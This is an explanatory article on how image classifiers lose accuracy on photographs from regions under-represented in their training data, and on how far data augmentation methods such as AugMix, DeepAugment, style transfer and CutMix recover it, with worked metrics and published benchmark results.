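# Geographic distribution shift in image classifiers, and whether data augmentation closes it

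## Why a classifier trained in one country can fail in another

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as "groom", "candle" or "railway station". Engineers train it on photographs that people have labelled, and the large collections of these come mostly from North America and Europe. Buildings, clothes, household goods and their surroundings look different elsewhere, and the same classifier tends to make more errors there. Researchers call this mismatch geographic distribution shift. One inexpensive response is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of existing images. The practical question is how much of the lost accuracy it recovers.

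*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) described an early case. The researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to search the web for pictures that fitted a given label and came from a community they identified with. In a spot check, the pictures for the label "groom, bridegroom" seemed to show Indian wedding traditions. The team then ran these pictures through a classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard benchmark collection for object recognition. It tended to label the grooms "chain mail", a kind of armour, and labelled others cloth, academic gown or vestment.

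Most of the wrong labels name things people wear, so the team checked whether unfamiliar wedding clothes caused the errors. They used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the output. In every picture they examined, the map highlighted the face and not the clothes. They called this surprising but did not explain it, so the cause of the errors remains unclear.

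A further test used web images that the team could place in particular countries. A second classifier, trained on the Open Images dataset, consistently gave photographs of American grooms a high likelihood of being grooms. Its scores for grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely, and many were low. Some other labels showed little difference between countries. The team acknowledges a weakness in the evidence, which is that web search and an image classifier helped select the test pictures. The test probably understates the gap as a result, because such tools miss pictures they cannot recognise, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

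### What a test score covers

A modern classifier is a neural network, a long series of calculations that turns an image's pixel values into one score per category. It outputs the category with the highest score. The calculations use millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program runs a labelled photograph through the network, computes how far the scores are from the correct label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It does this for the whole collection of photographs, usually many times.

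Training doesn't separate an object from its surroundings, so a classifier learns whatever in the images correlates with the labels. *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (Prabhu, Selvaraju et al., 2022) gives an example from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world. Most of its toothbrush pictures from North America and Europe show a bathroom, while the surroundings vary much more in the pictures from Asia, Africa and South America. A network trained on the North American and European pictures can lower its error on those pictures by using the bathroom as a sign of the toothbrush.

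An ordinary test will not expose it. Engineers hold back some of the labelled photographs, run the finished network on them and count the correct answers. Write $h$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label and $P$ for the distribution from which the collection comes, meaning the relative frequency of every possible pair of image and label. The test estimates

$$\mathrm{Acc}_P(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,h(x)=y\,].$$

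If a classifier scores 85% on 10,000 held-back photographs, the standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{0.85\times 0.15/10{,}000}$, or about 0.4 of a percentage point. This is a precise estimate of accuracy on $P$. If photographs in another country follow a distribution $Q$, accuracy there is a different quantity, $\mathrm{Acc}_Q(h)$, and a larger test set from $P$ does not help estimate it. An in-distribution test uses new images from the same distribution as the training images. From here on, "source" means the region whose labelled images trained the classifier, and "target" means the region where somebody tests or uses it.

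### Where the training photographs come from

Shankar and colleagues also tried to identify which countries the images in Open Images and ImageNet came from. They used text and web-address information to assign a country to roughly 2 million of the approximately 9 million images in Open Images. More than 32% of those 2 million came from the United States, and 60% came from the six best-represented countries, all in North America and Europe. China accounted for 1% and India for 2%. The team could locate a smaller share of the images in ImageNet. Of those located, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. The located images are not a random sample of either collection, but the team thought this was unlikely to change the broad pattern.

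Those figures describe older datasets. Many current models learn from far larger sets of images and captions scraped from the web, but these are geographically skewed too. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, profiled the English captions of three such sets, Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M (CC12M). They picked 20 common things, such as houses, kitchens, roads, cars and flags, and sampled up to a million captions for each one from each set. A language model extracted any place name from the caption, looked up possible matches in GeoNames, a database of the world's place names, and chose a country. A separate classifier discarded images that did not show the thing in question. On 5,000 hand-labelled captions, the country-finding step had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.93.

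Among captions that mention a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0%, while African countries account for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In each dataset, fifteen countries supply most of these captions (77.2% in Re-LAION2B-en, 74.0% in DataComp1B and 70.8% in CC12M), and twelve of the fifteen are the same in all three. How often a country appears correlates strongly with its nominal GDP (0.82) but only weakly with its population (0.26 in Re-LAION2B-en). Filtering a web collection to English also affects which places it covers. South America's share rises to 26.4% in Re-LAION's Spanish captions, and Asia's is 92.6% in the Hindi captions.

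These percentages need some care, because between 55% and 58% of the English captions name no place. The share is more than 80% for kitchen captions, against 17% to 31% for hotel captions, so the estimates are weakest for ordinary domestic interiors, where they would be most useful. A caption can also name a country without showing where the photo was taken, as "American flag" does. And the number of images is only a rough guide to what a network can learn from them. Basu and colleagues found that Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION2B-en but with less variety, because so many of the Norwegian pictures are of mountains, views and bridges.

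### Context, design, prior and concept

"Photographs look different there" covers several changes that call for different remedies. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, a benchmark of scenes and objects photographed in the United States and in Asia, separate them by factoring the joint distribution of images and labels. Any such distribution can be written as

$$P(x,y)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

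They then split each image $x$ into a foreground $f$, the salient objects, and a background $b$, everything else. In a picture of a living room the sofa and table are foreground, and the floor, walls and ceiling are background. The rules of probability give $P(b,f\mid y)=P(b\mid y)\,P(f\mid b,y)$. If one assumes that foreground and background are independent once the label is known, the last factor loses its dependence on $b$, and the result is

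$$P(x,y)=P(b\mid y)\;P(f\mid y)\;P(y).$$

Each factor can differ between source and target. A change in $P(b\mid y)$ is context shift, where the same kind of object appears in different surroundings, like the toothbrush outside the bathroom. A change in $P(f\mid y)$ is design shift, where the objects themselves look different. Kalluri and colleagues illustrate it with castles, candles and mailboxes. Design shift can also arise when every object is familiar and only the mix has changed, which Prabhu and colleagues call subpopulation shift. They found that brooms make up a much larger part of the "cleaning equipment" category in the Dollar Street images from Asia, Africa and South America than in those from North America and Europe.

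Prior shift is a change in $P(y)$, the frequency of the categories. In GeoNet, railway stations, outdoor markets and monasteries are common in the Asian images, and baseball stadiums are common in the American ones. Prior shift can cause errors even if every category looks the same everywhere. Suppose stadiums and stations are equally likely to produce an indistinct photograph of a crowd under a large roof. If the training set has nine stadiums for every station, the best guess is "stadium". That guess is right for nine in ten such photographs from the source region, but for only one in ten where the proportions are reversed.

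The independence assumption is plainly false for photographs. A poor camera blurs both the object and the wall behind it, and expensive furniture tends to stand in expensive rooms. The same problem affects overhead imagery. *OT on the Map* (2026) attributes the different look of houses in the United States and Egypt to architecture, urban planning and environment together, and it would be hard to assign each of those to the house or to its surroundings. The assumption can also hide a shift completely. Suppose that in both countries half of all kitchens have a gas stove and half have tiled walls, but the gas stoves are always in tiled kitchens in the source country and never in the target country. All three factors are then identical in the two countries, but no target kitchen has a combination of stove and walls that appears in the training set. Kalluri and colleagues present the assumption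 as a simplification, and the factorisation is best used to name the main changes, not to divide a measured loss into parts that add up to the total.

Labels can also differ between countries. Prabhu and colleagues mention, but do not test, that what people in one country call a "chair" may count as a "sofa" in another. The same image would then receive a different label in the target region, so no single answer from a network would be right in both places. This is called concept shift (they call it semantic drift). It is easy to confuse with design shift, because in both cases the things labelled "sofa" look different in the target country. Telling them apart requires showing the same photographs to people in both places and comparing their labels. The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy, because standard augmentation, which alters training images without knowledge of the target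 region, normally keeps each image's label and so cannot teach a network that a word is used differently there.

### Measuring the loss

The accuracy drop is the simplest measure. Let $A_S$ be the accuracy of a source-trained classifier on source test images and $A_T$ its accuracy on target test images. Then

$$\text{accuracy drop}=A_S-A_T .$$

Suppose a classifier labels 85% of source images correctly but only 50% of target images. Training in a different country may not explain all of this 35-percentage-point drop, because the target images may be harder to classify regardless of where the classifier was trained.

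*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, explains the problem with wheat. A program that finds wheat heads in overhead photographs of fields will do worse where farmers grow the plants closer together, because crowded heads are hard to pick out. It would do worse there even if all its training images had come from those same fields. The remedy is to keep the test images fixed and change the training images: train a second model on labelled target images and test both on the same target photographs. Such a target-trained model gives an estimate of what accuracy is attainable there. With $A_T^{*}$ for its accuracy, the drop splits into two parts:

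$$A_S-A_T=(A_S-A_T^{*})+(A_T^{*}-A_T).$$

If the hypothetical target-trained model reaches 84%, the target images are about as easy as the source images for a model trained on similar ones, and the change of region accounts for 34 points of the 35-point drop. If it reaches only 65%, the change of region accounts for 15 points, and the other 20 would remain after training on local images. In the actual wheat benchmark, a model trained only on the source countries scored 49.6% on the target, while one whose training set also included images from the test countries scored 63.3%. The gap is 13.7 points with test difficulty held constant.

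Noisy labels can lower a classifier's measured accuracy in the target region even if it works equally well there. Suppose that a classifier is right about 85% of images in both regions, that the source labels are all correct, and that one in five of the target labels is wrong. If the classifier's mistakes never match the wrong labels, it will score $0.85\times0.80=68\%$ on the target, a drop of 17 points. This is a real risk for photographs gathered from the web. Prabhu and colleagues found so much label noise in GeoYFCC, whose labels come from matching keywords in user tags, that they discarded many of its categories. Comparing the classifier with a target-trained model also helps here, but only partly. Both models are tested on the same faulty labels, but if the target training labels contain the same systematic mistakes, the target-trained model can learn those mistakes and score higher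 for repeating them.

The part of a drop in accuracy that difficulty and noise do not explain can also have more than one cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes a method that attributes a rise in a model's error to three things: more examples that are hard but were frequent in training, a changed relation between an example's features and its outcome, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. An unfamiliar style of mailbox would fall under the third, where additional or altered training images have the best chance of helping.

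To judge a remedy, one needs to know how far it moves the model towards what is attainable. The share of the gap closed puts a method's gain on target images over the distance between the unadapted model and the target-trained one. If the method brings target accuracy to $A_T^{m}$, then

$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{A_T^{m}-A_T}{A_T^{*}-A_T}.$$

A method that lifts the invented classifier from 50% to 60% closes $10/34$ of the gap, or about 29%. If the target-trained model had reached only 65%, the same ten points would have closed 67%. Kalluri and colleagues call this ratio relative accuracy gain. It is negative when a method makes results worse. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) applies the same ratio, image by image, to programs that find shadows in overhead pictures of cities. Matching the brightness of pictures from an unfamiliar city to that of the training cities gave median values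 between −2.72 and −1.55, much worse than leaving the pictures alone.

The ratio depends heavily on how good the target-trained model is, which depends on how many target images it had. *WILDS* notes that a fair comparison needs as many training images from the target as from the source, a condition its own datasets could not meet. GeoNet's object data also falls short, with 68,722 training images from Asia against 154,908 from the United States, so a model trained on the Asian images probably understates what is attainable in Asia. The Dollar Street experiment of Prabhu and colleagues has more target images than source images, about 7,000 against 2,600, so some of the gap between the two models may come from the extra images rather than geography.

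Geographic disparity compares regions with each other and needs neither a designated source nor a target-trained model. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, define it as the largest difference in one model's accuracy between any two regions. For $k$ regions with accuracies $A_1,\dots,A_k$,

$$\text{geographic disparity}=\max_{i,j}\,|A_i-A_j| .$$

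Geographic disparity, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst regions, shows differences that an average hides. A model with accuracies of 80%, 76%, 70% and 62% in four equally large regions has the same 72% average as a model that scores 72% in each, but the first has a disparity of 18 points and the second has none. Richards and colleagues found substantial disparities in all the models they tested, including the largest ones trained on images with captions. Like the accuracy drop, disparity doesn't account for the possibility that one region's photographs may be harder to classify than another's. It also doesn't measure the level of accuracy. A method that only lowered accuracy in the model's best region would reduce disparity without helping anybody, so a fall in disparity means little without the accuracy in each region.

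## What standard augmentation changes in an image

In standard augmentation, a program draws a random alteration $t$ from a fixed menu, applies it to a training image $x$ and, in most methods, keeps the label $y$. The classifier then trains on the pair $(t(x),y)$. Write $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the correct label, and $T$ for the distribution of alterations. Training looks for a classifier $h$ with a small value of

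$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\big[\,\ell(h(t(x)),y)\,\big],$$

where $P$ is still the source distribution. Many versions of one photograph now share a label, so the classifier does best by ignoring whatever differs between them. Researchers call this invariance to the alteration. It depends on the label surviving: if an alteration changes what the picture shows, training rewards a wrong answer.

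Random crops and left-right flips are the most common alterations. A crop takes part of the photograph and rescales it to the network's input size, which changes the object's position and size and may cut off an edge. A flip mirrors the picture. The label usually still applies, because a dog is still a dog when it faces the other way or stands at the edge of the frame. But a mirrored *b* is a *d*, and a tight crop from a photograph of a kitchen may show only wall. Researchers usually count crops and flips as part of ordinary training. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) applied them to every network they trained, including the baseline, so the gains they report are in addition to any from crops and flips.

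### Noise, paint and texture

Speckle noise makes a photograph grainy. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) produces it by multiplying each pixel value by $1+z$, with $z$ drawn from a normal distribution. If $z=0.1$, a bright pixel of value 0.8 becomes 0.88 and a dark one of value 0.1 becomes 0.11, so the grain is stronger in bright areas. Gaussian noise adds the random number to the pixel value instead, so the grain is about equally strong everywhere. Moderate noise should leave the label intact because it disturbs single pixels, while the outline of an object usually spans many.

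Style transfer is far more drastic. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program to repaint every picture in ImageNet once in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The new picture keeps the layout and large contours of the original but takes its surface texture from the painting. A lemur, for example, keeps its outline, but brushwork replaces its fur. The label still applies if the outline is enough to identify the animal, as it usually is for people.

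The repainting was meant to test for and correct texture bias, the hypothesised tendency of convolutional networks (CNNs, the standard type of image classifier at the time) to recognise objects mainly by local surface patterns such as fur, skin or brick, and much less by overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network commonly used in this research, chose it 22.1% of the time. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks, but the difference is too large to be explained by that or by the exclusion of answers that matched neither cue.

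A further experiment suggests why the bias arises. The team used networks that can only combine evidence from patches nine pixels on a side, and so cannot learn the shape of a whole object. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, such a network had the right label among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 10.0% when the team trained and tested it on repainted pictures. If small patches are enough to do well on the source images, nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to learn shape. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found something similar in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* when they filtered out everything but fine detail. People could hardly see anything in the filtered pictures, but networks trained on them still reached more than 50% accuracy on ImageNet.

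Training on the repainted pictures raised the share of shape answers from 22% to 81%. However, a ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures labelled 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76.1% for the usual training. Training on both kinds of picture recovered most of that loss, reaching 74.6%, and a final round of training on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%.

### AugMix and its consistency loss

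AugMix replaces the single large change with several small ones and averages them. Its menu contains simple operations such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways, reducing the number of colour levels and inverting the brightest pixels. For each photograph the program builds three chains, and each chain applies between one and three randomly chosen operations, one after another. Where an operation has a strength, such as the angle of a rotation, the program draws that at random too. Call the outputs of the chains $c_1(x)$, $c_2(x)$ and $c_3(x)$. The program then blends them pixel by pixel, and blends the result with the original:

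$$x_{\text{aug}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x),\qquad x'=m\,x+(1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}.$$

The weights $w_i$ are positive, add up to one and come from a Dirichlet distribution, which by default makes every way of dividing the total equally likely. The number $m$ comes from a Beta distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1 by default, so the unaltered photograph supplies half of the final image on average.

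Blending with the original is meant to keep the label correct. A long chain of operations can make a photograph unrecognisable, while a short one gives little variety. Averaging several short chains and mixing the result with the original gives varied pictures that all stay close to the photograph. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues also show that an alteration can make the label wrong, since changing a bird's colours can turn it into a bird of a different class.

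The program makes two altered copies of each photograph, $x'$ and $x''$. Let $p$, $p'$ and $p''$ be the probabilities that the network assigns to the categories for the original and for the two copies. The training loss is

$$\ell(p,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p;p';p''),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. This term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions disagree. To compute it, one takes their average $M=(p+p'+p'')/3$ and then

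$$\mathrm{JS}(p;p';p'')=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M]+\mathrm{KL}[p'\,\|\,M]+\mathrm{KL}[p''\,\|\,M]\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M]=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{M_k}.$$

Suppose a network with two categories, dog and cat, gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for one copy and 0.6 for the other. The average is 0.8, the three KL terms are about 0.037, 0.037 and 0.105 (with natural logarithms), and their mean, the divergence, is about 0.059. If all three predictions were 0.9, the divergence would be zero. The label $y$ appears only in the part of the loss for the original photograph, while the divergence term pulls the three predictions together. This trains the network directly for invariance, but it still assumes that the copies show the same thing as the original.

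Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributed on CIFAR-10-C, a test set of small pictures from ten categories, altered by a program that adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage. A network trained with crops and flips had an error rate of 26.9%. Training on the output of a single random chain lowered it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 14.7%. Blending several chains without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Most of the improvement came from the variety of the alterations.

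### DeepAugment and CutMix

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced, distorts a photograph by sending it through a separate neural network that outputs pictures. At random layers, the program changes that network's weights or activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes from the picture). It may set some to zero, flip their sign, transpose them or blur them together. The resulting picture has odd colours, smears or patterns that no simple edit would produce. The team used two such networks, one that compresses and restores images and one that sharpens them. They distorted the entire training set with each, then trained the classifier on the clean and distorted pictures together.

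The label should survive because both networks normally return a picture with the same content as the one they receive, and damaging them distorts that picture without replacing it. This isn't guaranteed for any single image, and the claim that the method keeps the picture's meaning is a judgment based on the results. The changes were not chosen with much care, and it seems to matter little which network does the distorting. With small, untrained networks with random weights, the classifier did about as well on the main test as with the two trained networks (an error of 57.6% against 57.8%), which again suggests that variety is what helps.

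CutMix gives up the assumption that the label survives and divides it between two categories. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, cut a rectangle out of one training image and filled the hole with the same rectangle from another. If the two images are $x_A$ and $x_B$, with labels $y_A$ and $y_B$, the new pair is

$$\tilde x=\mathbf M\odot x_A+(\mathbf 1-\mathbf M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda\,y_A+(1-\lambda)\,y_B .$$

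The mask $\mathbf M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Here $\lambda$ is the share of the image that comes from $x_A$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in AugMix). The program draws $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives the rectangle a width of $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and a height of $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, for an image of width $W$ and height $H$. With $\lambda=0.75$, the patch is half as wide and half as high as the image, so it covers a quarter of it. If that patch is cut from a cat image and pasted into a dog image, the new label is 75% dog and 25% cat.

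CutMix is meant to stop a classifier from depending on one distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head, since the pasted patch may cover it. The labels are rough, because a patch that fills a quarter of the image counts as 25% cat even if it shows only the lawn behind the cat. Still, CutMix works well on ordinary test images, and lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet from 23.68% to 21.40%. It is less clear whether this gain carries over to unfamiliar images. Yun and colleagues report that CutMix makes networks more robust to corrupted images, but when Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tested it on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, the average error was 30.3%, slightly worse than the baseline's 29.0%.

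### Corrupted photographs and artistic renditions

Researchers developed most of these methods to cope with poor image quality. The usual benchmark is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs, including noise, blur, simulated fog and compression damage, each at five strengths. The score, called mean corruption error, is the average ratio of a network's error on each corruption to that of AlexNet, an early neural network, so a network that does as badly as AlexNet scores 100. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's score from 76.7 to 53.6, although the training alterations included none of the test corruptions. The error on clean photographs rose only slightly, from 23.9% to 24.2%.

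Earlier research had questioned whether methods that succeed on simulated corruptions also help with real photographs. To test this, the team collected Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. The same two augmentations reduced the error on these from 58.7% to 51.7%, so the methods that helped with simulated blur also helped with real blur. However, the gain was nearly three times as large on ImageNet-C's four kinds of simulated blur, where the average error fell by about 20 points.

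ImageNet-R comes closest to testing a classifier on unfamiliar designs. It contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures, embroideries and other renditions of things from 200 ImageNet categories. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, so a network trained on it has seen very few renditions. The ImageNet-R images came from Flickr searches for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators picked out the correct pictures, and graduate students checked them again. The table gives ResNet-50's drop in accuracy from ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories to the renditions, then its error rate on each.

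| Training | Accuracy drop (points) | Error, ImageNet-R (%) | Error, ordinary photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.0 | 63.9 | 7.9 |
| Speckle noise | 54.0 | 62.1 | 8.1 |
| AugMix | 51.8 | 58.9 | 7.1 |
| DeepAugment | 50.3 | 57.8 | 7.5 |
| Style transfer | 49.6 | 58.5 | 8.9 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45.2 | 53.2 | 8.0 |

The best combination removes 10.8 points of a 56-point drop, or about a fifth, which is a meaningful improvement on pictures that nobody altered artificially. The pattern also fits the texture-bias hypothesis, since the alterations that disturb texture most helped more than plain noise did. But the augmented network still gets more than half of the renditions wrong. These results date from 2020 and come from a type of network that was already several years old, so they are better evidence of what augmentation does than of the error rates to expect from a current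 model.

### Which alterations help with which changes

Augmentation that makes a classifier more accurate on one kind of altered picture can make it less accurate on another. Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with added Gaussian noise and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 92% on pictures with shot noise, a related kind of grain, but fell from 90% to 72% on foggy pictures and from 82% to 57% on pictures with altered contrast.

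They explain this by the frequencies in an image. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies carry the broad changes in brightness and high frequencies carry the fine detail. Random noise has a larger share of high frequencies than a natural photograph, so a network trained on noisy pictures learns to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad patterns. Fog and low contrast disturb those broad patterns, so the network becomes more vulnerable to them.

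That explanation is incomplete, because training on low-frequency noise did not protect a network against fog. The team trained the network on noise with the same average strength as the fog at every frequency, which matched only one statistic of fog. The network's accuracy on foggy pictures went down, falling from 74% to 46% at the highest fog strength.

Varied alterations worked much better. AutoAugment uses a mixture of operations that a search program selected to raise accuracy on ordinary images. It increased average accuracy across the 15 corruptions from 77% to 86% and lowered accuracy below the baseline on only one. Yin and colleagues still doubted that augmentation alone would solve the problem.

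Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed the more general rule that an augmentation helps with corruptions that look like it. Networks trained on shifted and rotated pictures were much better at recognising pictures with motion blur, although no blur occurred in training, while networks trained on colour changes gained nothing. This is because blending several shifted copies of a picture produces an image that looks like a photograph taken with a moving camera.

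To measure this kind of similarity, the team took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and recorded $\varphi(x)$, the list of numbers in its last hidden layer, for a sample of images before and after an alteration. The average change,

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\varphi(t(x))-\varphi(x)\big],$$

describes the alteration $t$ as a point in space. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average point to the nearest of many alterations $a$ that the method produces:

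$$d=\min_{a}\;\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

The formula uses the nearest alteration rather than the average one because a few similar training examples can greatly reduce error. In a test with a mixture of blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), the error on noisy pictures stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had impulse noise.

The team then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained with combinations closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it. Brightness was among the exceptions, perhaps because it varies so much between pictures that the distance measure does not capture it well.

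Methods may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because they happen to resemble its corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested this by making ten new corruptions that were far from the old ones by their measure, at strengths that gave an ordinary baseline network about the same error (58.1% on the old corruptions and 57.7% on the new). With DeepAugment and AugMix, the error was 41.0% on the old and 48.3% on the new, so the advantage over the baseline shrank from 17.1 points to 9.4. The advantage of a method that adds noise to random patches shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. All six augmentation methods that they tried on ImageNet, alone or combined, did worse on the new set. Five networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation showed no such pattern, so the new corruptions probably weren't just harder.

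Augmentation is still a standard remedy for corrupted images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as a dominant direction in the field that consistently improves robustness. That is compatible with the results of Mintun and colleagues, whose best methods kept about half of their advantage on unfamiliar corruptions. But all of this evidence concerns corruptions, which Mintun and colleagues define as changes to colour, texture or geometry that typically leave the content of an image alone, whereas a mailbox of a different design changes the content.

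### A category with two designs

In the formula for training with augmentation, the photographs $x$ still come from the source distribution $P$, and the alterations are applied to them afterwards. A rotated, grainy or repainted American mailbox is still an American mailbox. If none of the alterations can turn it into a Japanese one, the training images will never include the Japanese design, however long training lasts. This suggests that standard augmentation should do little about design shift.

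An invented example makes the prediction more precise. Suppose that a category comes in two designs, A and B. In the source, 90% of the images show A and 10% show B. In the target, 20% show A and 80% show B. A classifier is right about 90% of the A images and 40% of the B images, wherever somebody took them. Its accuracy is

$$0.9\times90+0.1\times40=85\%$$

in the source and

$$0.2\times90+0.8\times40=50\%$$

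in the target, a drop of 35 points. In general, if design A has a share $s$ of the source and $r$ of the target, and the accuracies on the two designs are $a$ and $b$, then

$$\text{accuracy drop}=(s-r)(a-b).$$

Augmentation cannot change the shares $s$ and $r$, which are properties of the two regions, so it can reduce the drop only by narrowing the difference between $a$ and $b$. The table compares several possibilities.

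| What changes | Accuracy on A (%) | Accuracy on B (%) | Source (%) | Target (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 40 | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| Augmentation adds 2 points on both designs | 92 | 42 | 87 | 52 | 35 |
| Augmentation removes a tenth of all errors | 91 | 46 | 86.5 | 55 | 31.5 |
| Augmentation adds 10 points on B only | 90 | 50 | 86 | 58 | 28 |
| New images of B raise its accuracy to 80% | 90 | 80 | 89 | 82 | 7 |

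If the classifier gains two points on each design, it is better everywhere, but the drop is as large as before. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found something similar in another experiment, on photographs of clothes. They trained on pictures with a particular size, viewpoint, zoom and degree of obstruction, and tested on pictures in which one of these differed. AugMix raised mean average precision, a measure for images that can have several labels, from 77.6 to 80.4 on familiar pictures and from an average of 55.1 to 57.3 on the changed ones. The gap therefore went from 22.5 points to 23.1. The experiment varied how people photographed the clothes, so it illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence about design.

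In the row where augmentation removes a tenth of the errors on both designs, the drop shrinks by 3.5 points only because design B has more errors to remove. In later results, then, a small reduction in the drop is weak evidence that a method has dealt with an unfamiliar design. The ImageNet-R results are stronger evidence because the error on ordinary photographs stayed at about 8% while the error on renditions fell by more than ten points. The augmentations must therefore have helped with something specific to the renditions.

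New images of B help far more in this example, but only because it assumes that they raise accuracy on B to 80%. Results on ImageNet-R offer some support for that assumption. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, had an error of 57.5% on the renditions. DeepAugment and AugMix lowered this to 47.9%, while initial training on about a billion Instagram pictures, with hashtags as labels, lowered it to 24.2% instead. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues point out that Instagram has many artistic renditions. Initial training on 14 million images from the full ImageNet collection, which excludes renditions, lowered ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. The content of the extra images seems to have mattered more than having extra images at all, but the comparison isn't clean, because the Instagram set was also about seventy times larger and the team could not inspect it.

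### Why invariance might still help

The two-design example takes the 40% accuracy on B as given, but whether augmentation can raise it depends on why the classifier fails on B. Suppose A is a red-brick post office and B has the same windows, door and sign but white plaster walls. A network that relies on brick will fail to recognise B. If it trains on repainted pictures, in which the walls can have any surface, brick is no longer a reliable cue and the network has to use the windows, door and sign. It could then recognise B without any new photographs of it. Results on ImageNet-R show that this can happen. Training on distorted photographs helped a network recognise cartoons and embroideries, even though it had none to learn from.

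A similar argument applies to surroundings. A tight crop of a toothbrush often leaves out the bathroom, so the network must sometimes classify the toothbrush without it. The effect is probably weaker here because the bathroom remains in many of the crops and is still a good clue to the label when it appears. Style transfer changes the style of both the toothbrush and the bathroom but leaves the basin and the mirror where they were. None of the standard methods puts a toothbrush in a kitchen or a bedroom and keeps its label unchanged. CutMix can paste one there, but it also mixes in the label of the kitchen or bedroom image.

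Greater reliance on shape can also reduce accuracy. Japanese and European castles differ in outline at least as much as in material. If two designs share a texture but not a shape, a network that has learned to ignore texture can't use the one cue that would have carried over. The same training could thus raise accuracy on one category and lower it on another, and the average might hardly change.

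Experiments on photographs from different countries can separate these possibilities. If augmentation only makes a classifier invariant to the alterations it applies, it should help where cameras, light or image quality differ between regions. Where the objects themselves differ, it should raise source and target accuracy by similar amounts, so most of the drop in accuracy would remain. If texture or background mainly causes the failures, style transfer and DeepAugment should help clearly more on target images than on source images, as they did on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues saw little benefit on storefronts from another country and concluded that robustness involves more than texture bias.

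## Storefronts: trained in North America, tested in France

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues drew that conclusion from StreetView StoreFronts, a dataset they built to study what happens when the conditions of image collection change. They give the example of programs that detect diabetic eye disease, which did worse in clinics in Thailand than in the laboratory. Photographs from a new country often come from a different camera system and year as well, but Google Street View records all three for each picture, so the team could change one at a time.

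### How the team built the test

An object detector, a program that draws boxes around objects in a picture, cropped the storefronts from Street View images. Machine learning models and human annotators then labeled each crop with the category of the matching Google Maps listing. The team merged similar-looking business types, such as drugstores and pharmacies, which left 20 categories: auto shop, bakery, bank, beauty salon, car dealer, car wash, cell phone store, dentist, discount store, dry cleaner, furniture store, gas station, gym, hardware store, hotel, liquor store, pharmacy, religious institution, storage facility and veterinary care.

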